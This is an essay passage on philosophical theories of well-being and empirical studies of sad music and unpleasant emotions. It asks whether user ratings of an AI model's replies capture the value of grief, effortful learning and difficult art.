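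Heathwood doesn't dismiss ideals altogether. Someone who gives a friend the last slice of pizza while still craving it usually acts against their own interest. But giving it away may also be best for them if they would have felt guilty eating it and like seeing the friend enjoy it. So it matters whether the widow merely believes that a good wife should grieve, or feels somewhat drawn to her grief and would hate to lose it. Many mourners probably shift between the two within a day.

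### Learning to like difficult art

Challenging art poses a separate problem, because some readers want to acquire a taste for it. A reader may struggle with difficult fiction and mostly not enjoy it, but keep going because she suspects it contains something she can't yet see. If an assistant offers her a warm, easy story and a hard, disturbing one, the easy story attracts her more. Learning facts about the hard one, such as its plot, its reputation or how many readers were later glad they finished it, may not change that.

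In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) calls what this reader is doing aspiration. Callard distinguishes valuing something from believing it is valuable. To value something, you must also be emotionally sensitive to it, tend to see it as giving you reasons to act, and feel that these responses are warranted. Callard believes opera is valuable but doesn't value it, and anyone who knew her would be puzzled if she flew to Germany to hear some. An aspirant starts with something like that belief and works to acquire the rest.

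Callard contrasts aspiration with self-cultivation, in which people change themselves to serve values they already have. On a visit to relatives in Hungary, she decided that being a good guest required her to give up vegetarianism and even to enjoy the meat. She already valued hospitality, so she could see in advance what the change was for. But when she began graduate study in classics, she could have said only that she hoped for a fulfilling life. She worked through thousands of pages of translation, trying to learn to like it, and gradually came to see the value of the work as she did it.

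In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul raises a related difficulty about choices such as having a first child. Some experiences teach people what they could not have learned any other way, and some also change what they care about. Before an experience that does both, a person can't compare her options by imagining how each would feel, because she doesn't know what the experience will be like or what she will want afterwards. Paul suggests she choose by asking whether she wants to discover who she would become. Reading one hard story rarely changes a person as much as having a child does, but reading hard stories for twenty years might.

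If Callard and Paul are right, even honest and careful ratings can mislead in these cases. The aspiring reader's preference for the easy story accurately reflects her current taste, which she is trying to change. An assistant that learns from her ratings will keep serving that taste.

Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, doubts that any of this is unusual. He once hated running, but liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge. Running got easier, he noticed new things to enjoy in it, and eventually he loved it for its own sake. At each stage his ordinary desires gave him enough reason to continue. He makes a similar point about one of Callard's examples, a student who takes a music class because she wants to appreciate music and may have to bribe herself with chocolate to get through a symphony. She can't say much about why music matters, but she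 can say that it seems valuable and that people she respects love it. He argues that most people who act on purpose only partly understand their goals.

Katsafanas's point makes the problem with ratings much less puzzling, because the aspiring reader already wants to learn to like this kind of book, and an assistant could ask about that desire. But the assistant probably can't tell from her present desire how much success would be worth to her. The music student's wish to appreciate symphonies is so weak that she needs chocolate as an extra incentive, although the appreciation might one day be among the best things in her life. *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), an earlier chapter by Callard, makes this part of its account, in which the aspirant knows that her appreciation is defective and feels the need to improve it.

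Waiting to see what she prefers later raises another problem, because those preferences depend on which reader she becomes. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who would be dissatisfied with marriage if married, but would prefer marriage if single. In another case, the person would prefer whichever life they had chosen. In either case, the person has no stable point of view from which to compare the two lives. Parfit's method of comparing how glad the person would be in each life may help, but it needs a common scale for how glad she would be as someone who loves hard novels and how glad she would be as the person she would have been without them.

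The argument also doesn't apply to everyone. Someone who asks for a story on a free evening may want only a story. And people can work just as hard to acquire a taste for something worthless. Callard says she is assuming, for her essay, that the changes she discusses are for the better. To say which acquired tastes are improvements, a desire theorist has to appeal to somebody's desires.

### Whether anyone could be fully informed

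Paul's problem is a special case of a broader objection to full-information accounts. In 1988 David Velleman argued that a person's reaction to the facts depends on how she represents them to herself. The widow could learn what bereavement is like from statistics, a friend's story or a film, and each might leave her wanting something different, even if all three were accurate. So being informed doesn't by itself determine what she would want.

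Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable. To compare all the lives open to you, your informed self would need to know what each is like from the inside, including all your possible first kisses. But after experiencing a few of them, nobody can experience another as a first kiss. In *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's paper on LessWrong, Gwern explains that an informed self who lives the lives one after another carries memories from each into the next. Forgetting each life before starting another would avoid this, but it would produce separate verdicts that may conflict.

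Connie Rosati raised two further objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. The first is that you may not care what your ideal adviser wants. For example, to understand what it is like for your friends when you freely point out their faults, the adviser must empathize with them. If you lack empathy, her advice may not matter to you, and it is hard to see why it should define your good. The second is that no such adviser could exist. Fully appreciating a life of sympathy takes a different kind of person than fully appreciating a life of determined obtuseness, and someone who could be both might have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

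Shemmer argues that Railton's version is circular. The adviser needs some standard for adjusting her own desires to suit someone with different tastes and abilities. A connoisseur may love expensive wine and still advise her untrained self not to bother, because she wouldn't enjoy it enough to justify the price. To give that advice, she must already have an idea of what is good for her untrained self. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent doesn't help, because benevolence means wanting someone to do well, and the theory was supposed to explain what doing well is.

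The usual reply to Sobel and Rosati is to require less information. Norlin suggests counting what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing, which would avoid Rosati's objections and might even satisfy Rosati herself. Mark Murphy made a similar suggestion in 1999. Gwern rejects the assumption that the adviser must never make a mistake. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by treating people's ideals about what sort of person to be as part of their existing motivation. Sobel himself still wrote in 2009 that informed-desire accounts were the most plausible available.

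The modest reply is enough for ratings. A rater choosing between a hint and a solution needs to know only a few things she didn't know in the first minute, such as whether the hint worked, rather than what every possible life is like. A rating given after the exam could take some of those things into account. Shemmer's problem is harder to avoid, because anyone who designs an assistant to give people what an informed self would want for them has to decide what that self is trying to achieve.

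### Wants that seem beside the point

Desire theory can also count too many desires as relevant to a person's well-being. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers, but Parfit never hears of it. An unrestricted desire theory implies that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which he thinks is plainly wrong.

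Parfit considers a version called the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. Suppose a father in exile never learns what becomes of his children. On the Success Theory, his own life doesn't go worse if an avalanche kills one of them. It does go worse if their lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them, since he wanted to be a good parent and failed. Heathwood thinks the restriction excludes too much. If someone's heart is set on their team winning, the win is good for them, even though it isn't about their own life.

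The objection applies especially to paid raters. A rater who thinks the bereaved should face facts may choose the candid reply for that reason. The rater's desire is about how other people grieve, and satisfying it doesn't benefit the widow unless she shares it. The same is true of a rater who thinks nobody should ever upset a mourner.

The widow's own wants, many of which concern her husband, are a less clear case. She may want people to remember him as he was, including the bad temper that the funeral speeches left out. On a strict reading of the Success Theory, this wish doesn't count, although her wish to have been a good wife to him does. Heathwood would count both if she feels them. His view seems better suited to grief, because grief is largely about someone else.

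Even well-informed desires that are entirely about one's own life can be strange. Parfit recalls John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. Suppose he knows he could do important work in applied mathematics and still prefers to count grass. On the Success Theory, counting grass could be the better life for him. A more familiar case is a reader who knows difficult fiction well and, fully informed, would still choose an easy story every evening for the rest of her life, and desire theory gives no grounds for saying she is missing anything.

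Some defenders reply that real people who knew the facts would never want anything so odd. Parfit doesn't think this is enough, because anyone who admits that the grass-counter's preference would be bad for him has already given up the theory. Parfit points out that Sidgwick did give it up, which people who quote his "perfect forecast" seldom notice. Sidgwick concluded that a person's good is what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason, which implies that people have good reason to want some things whether or not they want them.

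## Objective-list theories and the value of grief, achievement and art

According to objective-list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them, so the reader who picks an easy story every evening may be missing something they have good reason to want. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, developing one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. His examples of bad things include being deceived or manipulated, and taking aesthetic pleasure in something that is in fact ugly.

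A desire theorist can accept much of this, because most people want knowledge and don't want to be deceived. But the desire theorist thinks deception is bad for you because you don't want it, while a list theorist thinks you don't want it because it is bad for you. So if someone believes false praise and really doesn't care whether it is true, only the list theorist can say they have lost something.

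### Lists and explanations

A theory of well-being can name the things that are good for people, or it can explain why they are good. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, compares the Ten Commandments, which list wrong acts, with the divine-command theory, which tries to explain what makes acts wrong. Desire theory explains why things are good for you by holding that they are good because you want them, and a list of them can be made by finding out what you want. An objective-list theory only has to provide the list.

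Hedonism then counts as a list theory too, with pleasure as its only item. Fletcher argues for this with the example of an ascetic who avoids pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul. If he feels some anyway, a hedonist has to say that it is good for him, even though he doesn't want it. So hedonists can't easily object that list theorists ignore what people want.

Some philosophers try to explain why the items on their list are good. In *Value Theory*, Hurka (2014) describes attempts to derive all human excellences from human nature. Aristotle thought reason was fundamental to human beings, Marx cooperative labour, and Nietzsche the will to power, so this approach can support very different lists. Hurka doubts that any single principle covers everything. Someone carrying out an intricate plan to hurt people may use as much reason as a benefactor, and a person in pain can still develop their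 nature.

Most list theorists therefore accept several separate goods. John Finnis proposed seven in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), and Fletcher lists six. In *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* (2013), Rice gives five examples and argues that people's considered judgements support a theory of this kind. Hurka lists five, according to a review of his book *The Best Things in Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

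| Philosopher | Goods |
|---|---|
| Finnis | Life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness, religion |
| Parfit (examples) | Moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, having children and being a good parent, knowledge, awareness of true beauty |
| Fletcher | Achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect, virtue |
| Hurka | Pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue, friendship |
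| Rice (examples) | Loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement, pleasure |

Objective-list theories don't list grief, frustration or disturbing novels as goods. If these have value, it is as part of something else, such as friendship, achievement or the appreciation of beauty. Fletcher's list includes neither art nor knowledge. He says he hasn't yet tested whether it needs an entry for art, and he suggests that when knowledge seems to benefit someone, the real benefit may be that they reached a goal or exercised a virtue.

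### What accurate ratings would leave out

Suppose a company fixed every defect in its ratings, so that users rated their own conversations years later, knowing all the consequences, and reported their satisfaction with perfect accuracy. A hedonist would have little to object to, but a list theorist could still object because satisfaction is at most one good among several. A student might be equally satisfied over her whole life whether she received a hint or the full solution, but understand mechanics only if she received the hint. A list theorist could then say the hint was better for her, even though her ratings would be the same in both cases.

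This gap would particularly disadvantage painful experience only if the goods missing from ratings come with pain more often than the goods that ratings record, but friendship, knowledge and play are often fun.

Users can also have their own views about what is good for them besides enjoyment. A student who thinks that understanding matters may give the hint the highest rating for that reason, even if she barely enjoyed it. Objective-list theories imply that people's approval doesn't make a response good for them, but people may still be good at recognizing which responses are good for them.

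### Sorrow at a real evil

In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore explained how a response to something bad can be good in itself. He argued that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. He thought pity for undeserved suffering is admirable in itself, not only because it leads people to help. Yet it requires awareness of something bad. To show that we don't admire the feeling alone, he imagined a man who pities somebody happily admiring a thing that deserves admiration. The man's pity has no value, because there is nothing to pity.

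Moore thought that a situation containing a real evil is always bad on balance, even when it includes pity for that evil. But when nobody can undo the evil, he thought the right feeling toward it makes the situation less bad, whatever the feeling leads to.

Thomas Hurka built a general theory on this idea in *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001). His *Right Act, Virtuous Motive* (2010) restates the theory that loving a good thing for itself is a further good, and so is hating an evil, which includes being pained by it. Loving evil and hating good are further evils. The strength of the attitude should match its object, so if one person's pain is five times as intense as another's, you should ideally be five times as pained by it. Hurka adds that an attitude always has less value than its object, so compassion can never make it a good thing that somebody was in pain.

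The Moore-Hurka principle extends easily to bereavement. The husband's death is a great evil, and the widow's sorrow is a negative attitude toward it. Philosophers call such an emotion fitting because its object merits it. The principle implies that her sorrow is good in itself, so a reply that distracted her from it would take away something good along with the pain.

How good it is to grieve depends on quantities that nobody can measure. Suppose, for illustration, that a death counts as −100, the fittingness of the widow's sorrow as +40 and its pain as −30. The total is −90, which is better than the −100 of a death that nobody mourns. If the pain were −60, the total would be −120, and numbness would be preferable even though her sorrow was just as fitting. The principle can therefore support giving a soothing reply to a widow who has barely slept in three weeks. Hurka treats malicious pleasure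 in a similar way, as good because it is pleasure and evil because it is malicious, with the evil usually greater than the good.

Those totals also measure how good the situation is, which may differ from how well her life is going. Hurka classes fitting sorrow as a virtue, so it benefits the widow only if virtue is good for the person who has it. He thinks it is, and Fletcher includes virtue on his list. A hedonist would say that her sorrow may make her a better person without making her better off. Shelly Kagan asks whether, having lost someone you love, you would really prefer to feel no grief at all. He thinks it would be better for you to feel pain. Many people will agree, but a desire theorist can also explain their answer by saying that they want not to be indifferent.

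### Moller on quick recovery

Bereaved spouses often recover faster than they or anyone else expected, many of them within months. Moller (2007), in *Love and Death*, finds this both welcome and disturbing. He thinks the survivors did care about their partners, because before the death they made sacrifices for them and suffered over even their minor misfortunes. But he argues that a quick recovery shows how important the dead person was to the survivor. A baseball player is important to a team if losing him wrecks its season. Similarly, if a widow's life soon goes as well as it did before, her husband was less important to it than they had both believed. She may have badly needed a companion, but someone else could fill that role.

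Moller also worries that resilience deprives people of insight. He thinks emotions are part of how people perceive value, so a widow who stops hurting can no longer fully take in what she has lost. To show that something must count against painless recovery, he imagines the Super-resilient, who would risk their lives for their spouses but shrug and check what is on television when a spouse dies in front of them. At the other extreme, the Sub-resilient still hurt as much fifty years after a loss as they did in the first half hour. Moller doesn't recommend their condition. He claims only that there is something to regret about resilience, not that it is bad overall.

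The argument from importance seems weaker than the argument from insight. The baseball comparison measures how much a team needs a player, but a husband can matter a great deal to someone who can function without him. The worry about insight may also miss what people dread. In *Love and Death: The Problem of Resilience*, Aaron Smuts argues that the trouble with getting over someone is simply that we will no longer care for them. If he is right, a reply that eased the widow's pain without weakening her attachment would do her little harm.

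### Cholbi on self-knowledge

Meursault, in Albert Camus's novel *The Stranger*, feels no grief at his mother's death and is spared a great deal of misery. In *Finding the Good in Grief*, Cholbi (2017) pities Meursault anyway and tries to explain what he missed. Cholbi denies both that the pain of grief is secretly pleasant and that it is only something to endure for a benefit, like the sting of a vaccination. If it were only that, then of two siblings who had been equally close to their dead father, the one who hurt less would have the better grief, which Cholbi doesn't find at all obvious. Augustine seems to have been drawn to the pain, since he wrote in his *Confessions* that after a friend's death he had "no delight but in tears".

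Cholbi compares this with running. When he was younger, he ran thirty miles or more a week and came to find painless runs unsatisfying. Running still hurt, and he would have avoided that pain elsewhere, but it had become part of an activity he valued as a whole. Similarly, cutting Juliet's suicide wouldn't improve *Romeo and Juliet*.

Cholbi argues that grief is valuable because it brings self-knowledge. People grieve for those with whom they had relationships that help make them who they are, so a death both prompts and helps them to learn about themselves. The publisher's summary of Cholbi's later book, *Grief*, describes this as growing in self-knowledge "by fashioning a new identity". Most objective lists include knowledge, so even someone who doubts that sorrow is good in itself would have reason to value grief.

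But a lot of ordinary grief doesn't seem to teach people much about themselves. Someone whose grandfather dies after a long illness may feel exactly the sorrow his death merits and learn nothing new. And if self-knowledge is what makes grief worthwhile, the widow might get some of it less painfully, from a diary or a friend's questions. An assistant would then have a reason to ask her about her husband, but no reason to keep her in pain.

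### Marušić on why grief fades

Berislav Marušić's mother died suddenly in 2007, at 55, and he expected the pain to last for the rest of his life. Within a few weeks he was living more or less as before. In *Do Reasons Expire?*, Marušić (2018) finds this hard to understand. His reason for grieving was that his mother had died. She is still dead, and she still matters to him, yet it doesn't seem wrong for him to grieve less.

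The natural explanation for why Marušić stopped grieving for his mother is that he had children to look after and a job to do, and would have gone to pieces otherwise. Marušić thinks these are reasons of the wrong kind. They show that it was useful to stop grieving, much as someone might show that a belief is comforting without showing that it is true. His grief was about his mother, not about what he needed. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has a better explanation, that mourners adjust their expectations and the dead person gradually becomes less central to their lives. Marušić accepts this as a partial explanation. But when his mother missed the birth of her grandchildren, he saw her absence from his life as a further reason to grieve.

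Marušić concludes that reasons for grief do expire, but that mourners can't understand why while they attend to the loss itself. They have a kind of double vision, in which they can focus on the person who died or on their own recovery, and each view blurs the other. In an essay for general readers, *The loss remains, so why does intense grief usually fade?*, he imagines designing a Dungeons and Dragons character who is sensitive enough to have friends and resilient enough to survive losing them. This design makes sense to the designer, but to the character in mourning, it would change the subject from the loss.

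Ratcliffe, Richardson and Millar (2023), in *On the Appropriateness of Grief to its Object*, think the puzzle comes from a mistake about what grief concerns. On their account, its main object is the possibilities lost from the mourner's life, and grief responds to these over time. So its fading need not mean that the mourner has stopped responding to her reasons for grief.

Marušić's double vision fits the two replies to the widow fairly well. Advice on sleep and distraction treats her as someone recovering, while a question about what her husband was like turns her attention back to him. She may need both in the same week. If Marušić is right that it is reasonable for grief to fade, helping her recover doesn't wrong her or her husband, and the fact that her sorrow is fitting is not a reason to prolong it.

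### Difficulty as part of achievement

Gwen Bradford, in *Achievement* (2015), argues that an achievement consists of a process and a product. The process must be difficult, meaning that it takes enough intense effort, and the person must bring about the product competently and not by luck. On Bradford's account, difficulty is also part of what makes achievements valuable. Sustained effort exercises the will, competence exercises reason, and exercising these characteristic human capacities well is good in itself. The product can be worth very little, as when a climber reaches a summit and comes straight back down, or a student solves a problem whose answer is printed at the back of the book.

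The full solution gives the student the product without most of the process, so she has achieved less than she would have with the hint, no matter how pleased she is with the solution.

Hurka explains the value of achievement by its structure. In achievement, the world comes to match a goal in someone's mind, just as in knowledge the mind comes to match the world. An achievement is worth more when it requires many smaller goals as steps toward a larger one, which is why complex and challenging activities rank highly. By Hurka's measure, a gifted student who easily works through an intricate proof may achieve as much as a classmate who struggles with it for an hour. On Bradford's account, the classmate's effort adds value, unless we also count the years of practice that made the proof easy for the gifted student.

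Bradford's account has trouble with effort that serves no purpose. The student needs more willpower to solve the problem in a noisy bar than in a library, but it is hard to believe that the noise does her any good. Bradford's defenders could reply that the extra effort has some value but would have been better spent on another problem. This reply is reasonable, and it also applies to the hint. If the student has three other assignments due, the half-hour she saves by taking the solution might go into an achievement she cares about more.

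On Bradford's account, achievement also differs from grief in that it does not require pain. If a pill removed the student's frustration but left her effort just as intense, she would achieve exactly as much, but a pill that removed the widow's sorrow would remove the fitting response itself. Many people enjoy intense effort, so ratings that neglected achievement would also undervalue plenty of enjoyable work. To show that such ratings undervalue painful experience, one must add that the valuable kind of effort usually feels bad in practice.

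### Hume's puzzle and painful art

In *The Stranger, the Saint, and Grief's Goodness*, Cholbi introduces grief through a puzzle about theatre. In "Of Tragedy" (1757), David Hume asked why audiences seem to enjoy a tragedy more the more it distresses them. He answered that their pleasure in the writer's eloquence and skill overpowers the sorrow and converts its force into more pleasure. If this is right, a good tragedy is a pleasant experience overall, and a rating of how much people enjoyed it could capture everything they value in it.

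Hume's answer explains the appeal of *King Lear* better than the appeal of a story that leaves its reader upset all evening. In *The Paradox of Painful Art* (2007), Aaron Smuts denies that audiences always end up with more pleasure than pain. He argues that people seek out painful art for the experience, because it lets them feel things that would be dangerous or damaging to feel in real life. They can value that experience, he argues, without finding it pleasant. A reader who says she didn't enjoy a disturbing story may still have had the experience she wanted.

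Smuts's claim is about what people seek, and people also seek worthless things. A list theorist can return to Moore for a claim about value. Appreciating a tragedy requires awareness of terrible things, but they are fictional, so nobody has to suffer them. Moore therefore held that appreciating tragedy is a great good on balance, whereas pity for real suffering always belongs to a situation that is bad on balance. Painful art is the easiest of the three cases for a list theorist, since the only real suffering is the reader's own.

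However, a clumsy story about a dying child can upset a reader as much as a great one, so distress isn't evidence of quality. The lists that include beauty or aesthetic experience favour good art, and a warm, easy story can be good art. A list theorist should want the assistant to write the better story, whether or not it upsets the reader.

### Who writes the list

A sceptic might suspect that difficult fiction is on the list because someone who teaches it put it there. Fletcher replies that every theory of well-being has to stop explaining somewhere. A hedonist can't give an informative reason why pleasure is good for people, and a desire theorist can't give one for why it is good for people to get what they want. He also proposes a test for adding items to the list. Imagine two people with identical goods, then give one of them something extra, such as aesthetic appreciation. If that person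 seems better off, and nothing already on the list accounts for the difference, the new item probably belongs there.

The test depends on the judgement of whoever does the imagining, and the resulting lists differ. Finnis includes religion but not pleasure, while Fletcher includes pleasure but not religion. This disagreement is a more pressing problem for anyone who wants to train an assistant on a list than for a philosopher, because the choice of list may affect millions of people.

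Critics also call list theories elitist. Fletcher answers that a list states what benefits people, which doesn't entitle anyone to force those benefits on them. This is correct, but it doesn't settle the matter for a developer, because an assistant asked for a story has to write one kind or another. A better answer is that lists leave people a lot of room to choose. Hurka points out that someone faced with several goods of roughly equal value could pursue a mixture or concentrate on one. A nurse who spends her free evenings with friends isn't making a mistake by not reading hard novels.

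### Pain remains bad

Almost every list theorist agrees that pain is bad, and some hold that a pain is worse than an equally intense pleasure is good. Hurka rejects the view that virtue outweighs any amount of pain, because it implies that a good person in constant agony has an overwhelmingly good life. So anyone who uses an objective list to defend the candid reply has to argue that it does this widow enough good to justify the pain it causes her.

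How bad the widow's pain is may also depend on whether she dislikes it. Parfit notes that people who take certain drugs report that a sensation feels the same but that they no longer dislike it. He takes this to suggest that the badness of a pain consists in its being disliked. If Augustine didn't dislike his tears, they may not have been bad for him at all. But the widow has asked how to stop hurting, which suggests that she does dislike her pain.

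### Caring about what is good

Peter Railton made the most influential objection to objective lists. He wrote that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that what is good for someone might fail to engage them in any way. It would be strange, for example, to congratulate a student on how well her life is going because she has learned so much physics, if she hated all of it and never wanted to know any.

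Fletcher agrees that this objection refutes some lists, such as one on which certain social roles are good even for people who loathe them, but he replies that everything on his own list involves a favourable attitude. Friendship requires affection and achievement requires an aim, so nobody could have these goods and be wholly indifferent to them. His reply works well for friendship. It works less well for achievement, because a student may aim to solve a problem just because the course is compulsory. It doesn't help lists that include knowledge, because people can acquire knowledge without caring about it.

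Parfit suggests a more thorough solution, a hybrid theory on which what is good for people is to engage with things that are really good and to care about them. Knowledge without any interest in it may be worth little, and so may enjoyment of something worthless, but the combination may be worth a great deal. Hedonists argue that enjoyment must be what matters, because knowledge or love would not be good for someone who neither enjoyed it nor wanted it to continue. Parfit points out that this argument assumes the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Hurka finds a similar structure in Mill's higher pleasures. Reading poetry has no value for someone who gets no pleasure from it, but for someone who does, it is better than an equally pleasant game of pushpin.

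The simplest way to write such a theory is as a product:

value for the person = quality of the thing × how much the person cares about it

Suppose a story's value to a reader is its quality multiplied by how much she cares about it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The hard story has a quality of 8 and she cares about it at 0.2, so it is worth 1.6 to her. The easy one has a quality of 3 and she cares about it at 0.9, so it is worth 2.7, and she is right to prefer it tonight. If a few years of reading raised her interest in hard stories to 0.7, one of the same quality would be worth 5.6. Nobody has such a scale for stories, and the true relation is surely messier. But the example shows how a rating from a reader like Callard's aspirant can correctly reflect what a story is worth to her tonight and still reveal little about the quality of what she could come to care about.

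A hybrid theory makes approval harder to criticize than a plain list does, because critics can no longer dismiss what the user feels. How much harder depends on whether caring about something means enjoying it or wanting it. If it means enjoying it, as it does for Mill, the widow's grief and the student's joyless half-hour have almost no value in themselves. If it means wanting it, a widow who wants to go on missing her husband can benefit from grief that she doesn't enjoy at all. Parfit doesn't choose clearly between the two. He describes the good life as one of knowledge, love and beauty, strongly wanted, but he also says that these things have no value if they are entirely without pleasure. The case against approval is much stronger if caring means wanting, provided that mourners, students and readers often do want the experiences that hurt them.

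## Whether people want negative experiences for themselves or for their results

Most people who have a tooth filled want a healthy tooth and would gladly skip the drilling. If mourners, students and readers also want painful experiences only for their results, a hedonist can subtract the pain from the pleasures it leads to, and a full count of pleasures and pains would in principle capture everything these people care about. But if they want the painful experience for itself, even a perfect count would leave out something they value.

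Pain could also matter as part of a larger experience, as it did on Cholbi's long runs. He didn't just put up with it to get something else, because removing it would have spoiled what he wanted.

One way to tell these possibilities apart is to offer people the benefits without the pain and see whether they accept. Few relevant studies do exactly this, though some come close. Their results matter most for desire theories, and for hybrid theories that require people to want what is good for them. They matter less for the view that sorrow is good because it is fitting, since that view can be true even if few people want sorrow.

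### Sad music, tragedy and horror

People seek out unpleasant feelings most openly in art. *Liking music with and without sadness* (Schubert, 2024) cites estimates that 25% to 50% of people say music they love can make them feel negative emotions such as sadness.

The Distancing-Embracing model, which Winfried Menninghaus and colleagues proposed in 2017, explains this partly by distance. People watching a tragedy know that it is art, that they are safe and can leave, and usually that nobody really died. In 2014 Valentin Wagner and colleagues showed people photographs of disgusting things, described either as art or as material for teaching hygiene. People who thought they were looking at art reported more positive feelings but just as much disgust. Distance seems to allow enjoyment without removing the unpleasant emotion.

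People may prefer a sad story to a cheerful one partly because of distance, and partly because unpleasant emotions hold attention, feel intense and stay in memory, which are effects artists want their work to have. A story that alternates fear and relief is less likely to bore people than one that is pleasant throughout. Beautiful language or music makes sadness easier to enjoy, and audiences may find meaning in terrible events. People who know fairy tales can tolerate the wolf because they expect a happy ending.

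Li and Tsai (2025), in *Neural correlates of aesthetic tragedy*, describe earlier research in which people tended to avoid content they expected to upset them, but were more willing to view it when it was presented as art, apparently because they expected art to give them more insight. On this account, people seem to accept the distress to gain the insight. Li and Tsai also scanned the brains of 18 listeners who knew classical music well. Tragic themes produced more activity than joyful ones in areas that Li and Tsai link to finding meaning and controlling emotion, which they take as support for this account. But a scan can't show whether listeners wanted the tragic feeling or merely tolerated it.

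Several studies suggest that people enjoy sad art because it moves them. Julian Hanich and colleagues showed viewers 38 film clips and found that the sadder a clip made people feel, the more they wanted to see the whole film. The link disappeared after the researchers accounted for how moved people were. Vuoskoski and Eerola (2017), in *The Pleasure Evoked by Sad Music Is Mediated by Feelings of Being Moved*, found the same for music. Their 308 participants, mostly Finnish, listened online to excerpts from five sad pieces and rated their feelings and their liking from 0 to 100. The table gives the average correlation between each feeling and liking, where 1 means the two ratings always rose together and −1 means one always fell as the other rose.

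| Feeling | Correlation with liking |
|---|---|
| Moved | 0.69 |
| Peaceful | 0.56 |
| In awe | 0.52 |
| Melancholic | 0.36 |
| Sad | 0.22 |
| Powerless | −0.05 |
| Anxious | −0.29 |

Listeners liked an excerpt somewhat more when it made them sadder, and less when it made them anxious. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra unit of sadness went with 0.43 more units of feeling moved, and each of those went with 0.68 more units of liking. The product, about 0.29, is enough to account for the whole link between sadness and liking, which was 0.25. When people were equally moved, being sadder made no reliable difference to how much they liked the excerpt. Taken at face value, this means people would like a piece just as much if it moved them equally without saddening them.

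However, sadness may be part of being moved. For *Lay conceptions of “being moved” (“bewegt sein”) include a joyful and a sad type* (2022), Schindler, Wagner and colleagues asked 106 people to describe an experience that had moved them and what being moved means in general. The experiences fell into a joyful group and a sad group. Schindler and colleagues conclude that being moved is pleasant overall but typically includes unpleasant elements. If so, adjusting for how moved people are also removes some of what sadness contributes. Vuoskoski and Eerola suggest that sadness may add to enjoyment by making people feel more moved. Their ratings also can't establish causation, and people may have felt moved partly because they liked the music.

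Schubert came closer to offering people the benefits without the pain. He asked 50 people, mostly music undergraduates, to choose a piece that they loved and that made them sad. They picked works such as Beethoven's "Moonlight" Sonata and songs by Taylor Swift, and rated their liking at 90 out of 100 on average. He then asked them to imagine that the sadness disappeared while their other feelings stayed the same. On a scale from −2 (they would like the piece a lot less) to +2 (a lot more), the average answer was −0.83, close to "a little less". When he asked directly, 82% said the sadness added to their enjoyment.

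This conflicts with Vuoskoski and Eerola's results, which imply that listeners would lose nothing without the sadness if they stayed equally moved. Schubert's listeners expected to lose something. Schubert argues that "sad" and "moved" overlap in meaning, so people who feel one readily report the other. He also notes that when researchers choose the music, few participants may feel strong sadness at something they love. A weak correlation across all participants would then be little evidence about those who do.

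But someone asked to imagine the "Moonlight" Sonata without the sadness it evokes may simply picture a blander piece. Schubert's participants had also chosen music they both loved and found sad, so almost any change could look like a loss, just as people in the experience-machine studies often preferred the life they already had. Another 53 people chose music that moved them and imagined not being moved, and their average answer was almost the same, at −0.77.

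Both findings make sense if sadness is part of the experience. It is hard to separate statistically from being moved, and listeners can't imagine removing it without damaging the rest. Fear may work similarly for people who like horror films. In 2007 Eduardo Andrade and Joel Cohen found that people who usually avoided such films tended to feel only afraid while watching them. Fans tended to feel both afraid and happy while watching, so they weren't just enduring the fear for the relief afterwards.

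Fiction is closer to the reader's choice between an easy story and a hard one. *Different routes to liking* (Mak, Faber and Willems, 2022) combined three studies in which 270 people read literary short stories in Dutch. The readers' descriptions fell into five groups (interest, sadness, suspense, amusement and beauty), and readers differed in which of these went with liking a story. "Deeply moving" was grouped slightly more with suspense than with sadness, so sadness and being moved may be less closely linked in fiction than in music.

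Bruns, Pombo and colleagues (2023), in *Emotions of subject and object affect beauty differently for images and music*, had 69 people judge the beauty of songs, paintings and nature photographs after either 2 or 20 seconds. The happier a song or image seemed, the more beautiful people found it after either duration. How sad it seemed mattered more after 20 seconds than after 2.

People who love sad music therefore seem to want the sadness, at least as part of the music. But they also like the experience, so approval ratings can reflect its value. These studies provide little evidence about readers who want to have read a disturbing story but don't enjoy reading it.

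### Wanting to feel worse in everyday life

Outside art, researchers use the term contra-hedonic motivation for wanting to feel worse, or less good, than one does. Riediger, Schmiedek and colleagues (2009), in *Seeking Pleasure and Seeking Pain*, also include wanting to keep an unpleasant feeling. They gave mobile phones to 378 people in Germany, aged 14 to 86. Participants reported about 55 times each, over several weeks, how joyful, content, interested, angry, nervous and downhearted they were. For each feeling, they also said whether they wanted to dampen, maintain or enhance it, or leave it alone.

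On average, people wanted to gain or keep a pleasant feeling, or reduce an unpleasant one, in 92.4% of their reports. In 15.0%, they had a contra-hedonic wish, meaning they wanted to keep or intensify an unpleasant feeling or dampen a pleasant one. A single report could contain both kinds of wish. For someone of average age, the estimates per hundred reports are about 11 wishes to keep an unpleasant feeling, 8 to dampen a pleasant one, and 2 to intensify an unpleasant one. Contra-hedonic wishes were most common among adolescents.

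The participants didn't give reasons for their contra-hedonic wishes. These wishes depended less on current mood than their other wishes did, which Riediger and colleagues think fits a practical purpose, such as staying angry enough to win an argument. But participants wanted to keep an unpleasant feeling in 10.4% of the reports in which they also felt good, compared with 7.0% of the others. That looks more like wanting the experience for itself, as when people enjoy the mixture of feelings in sad music.

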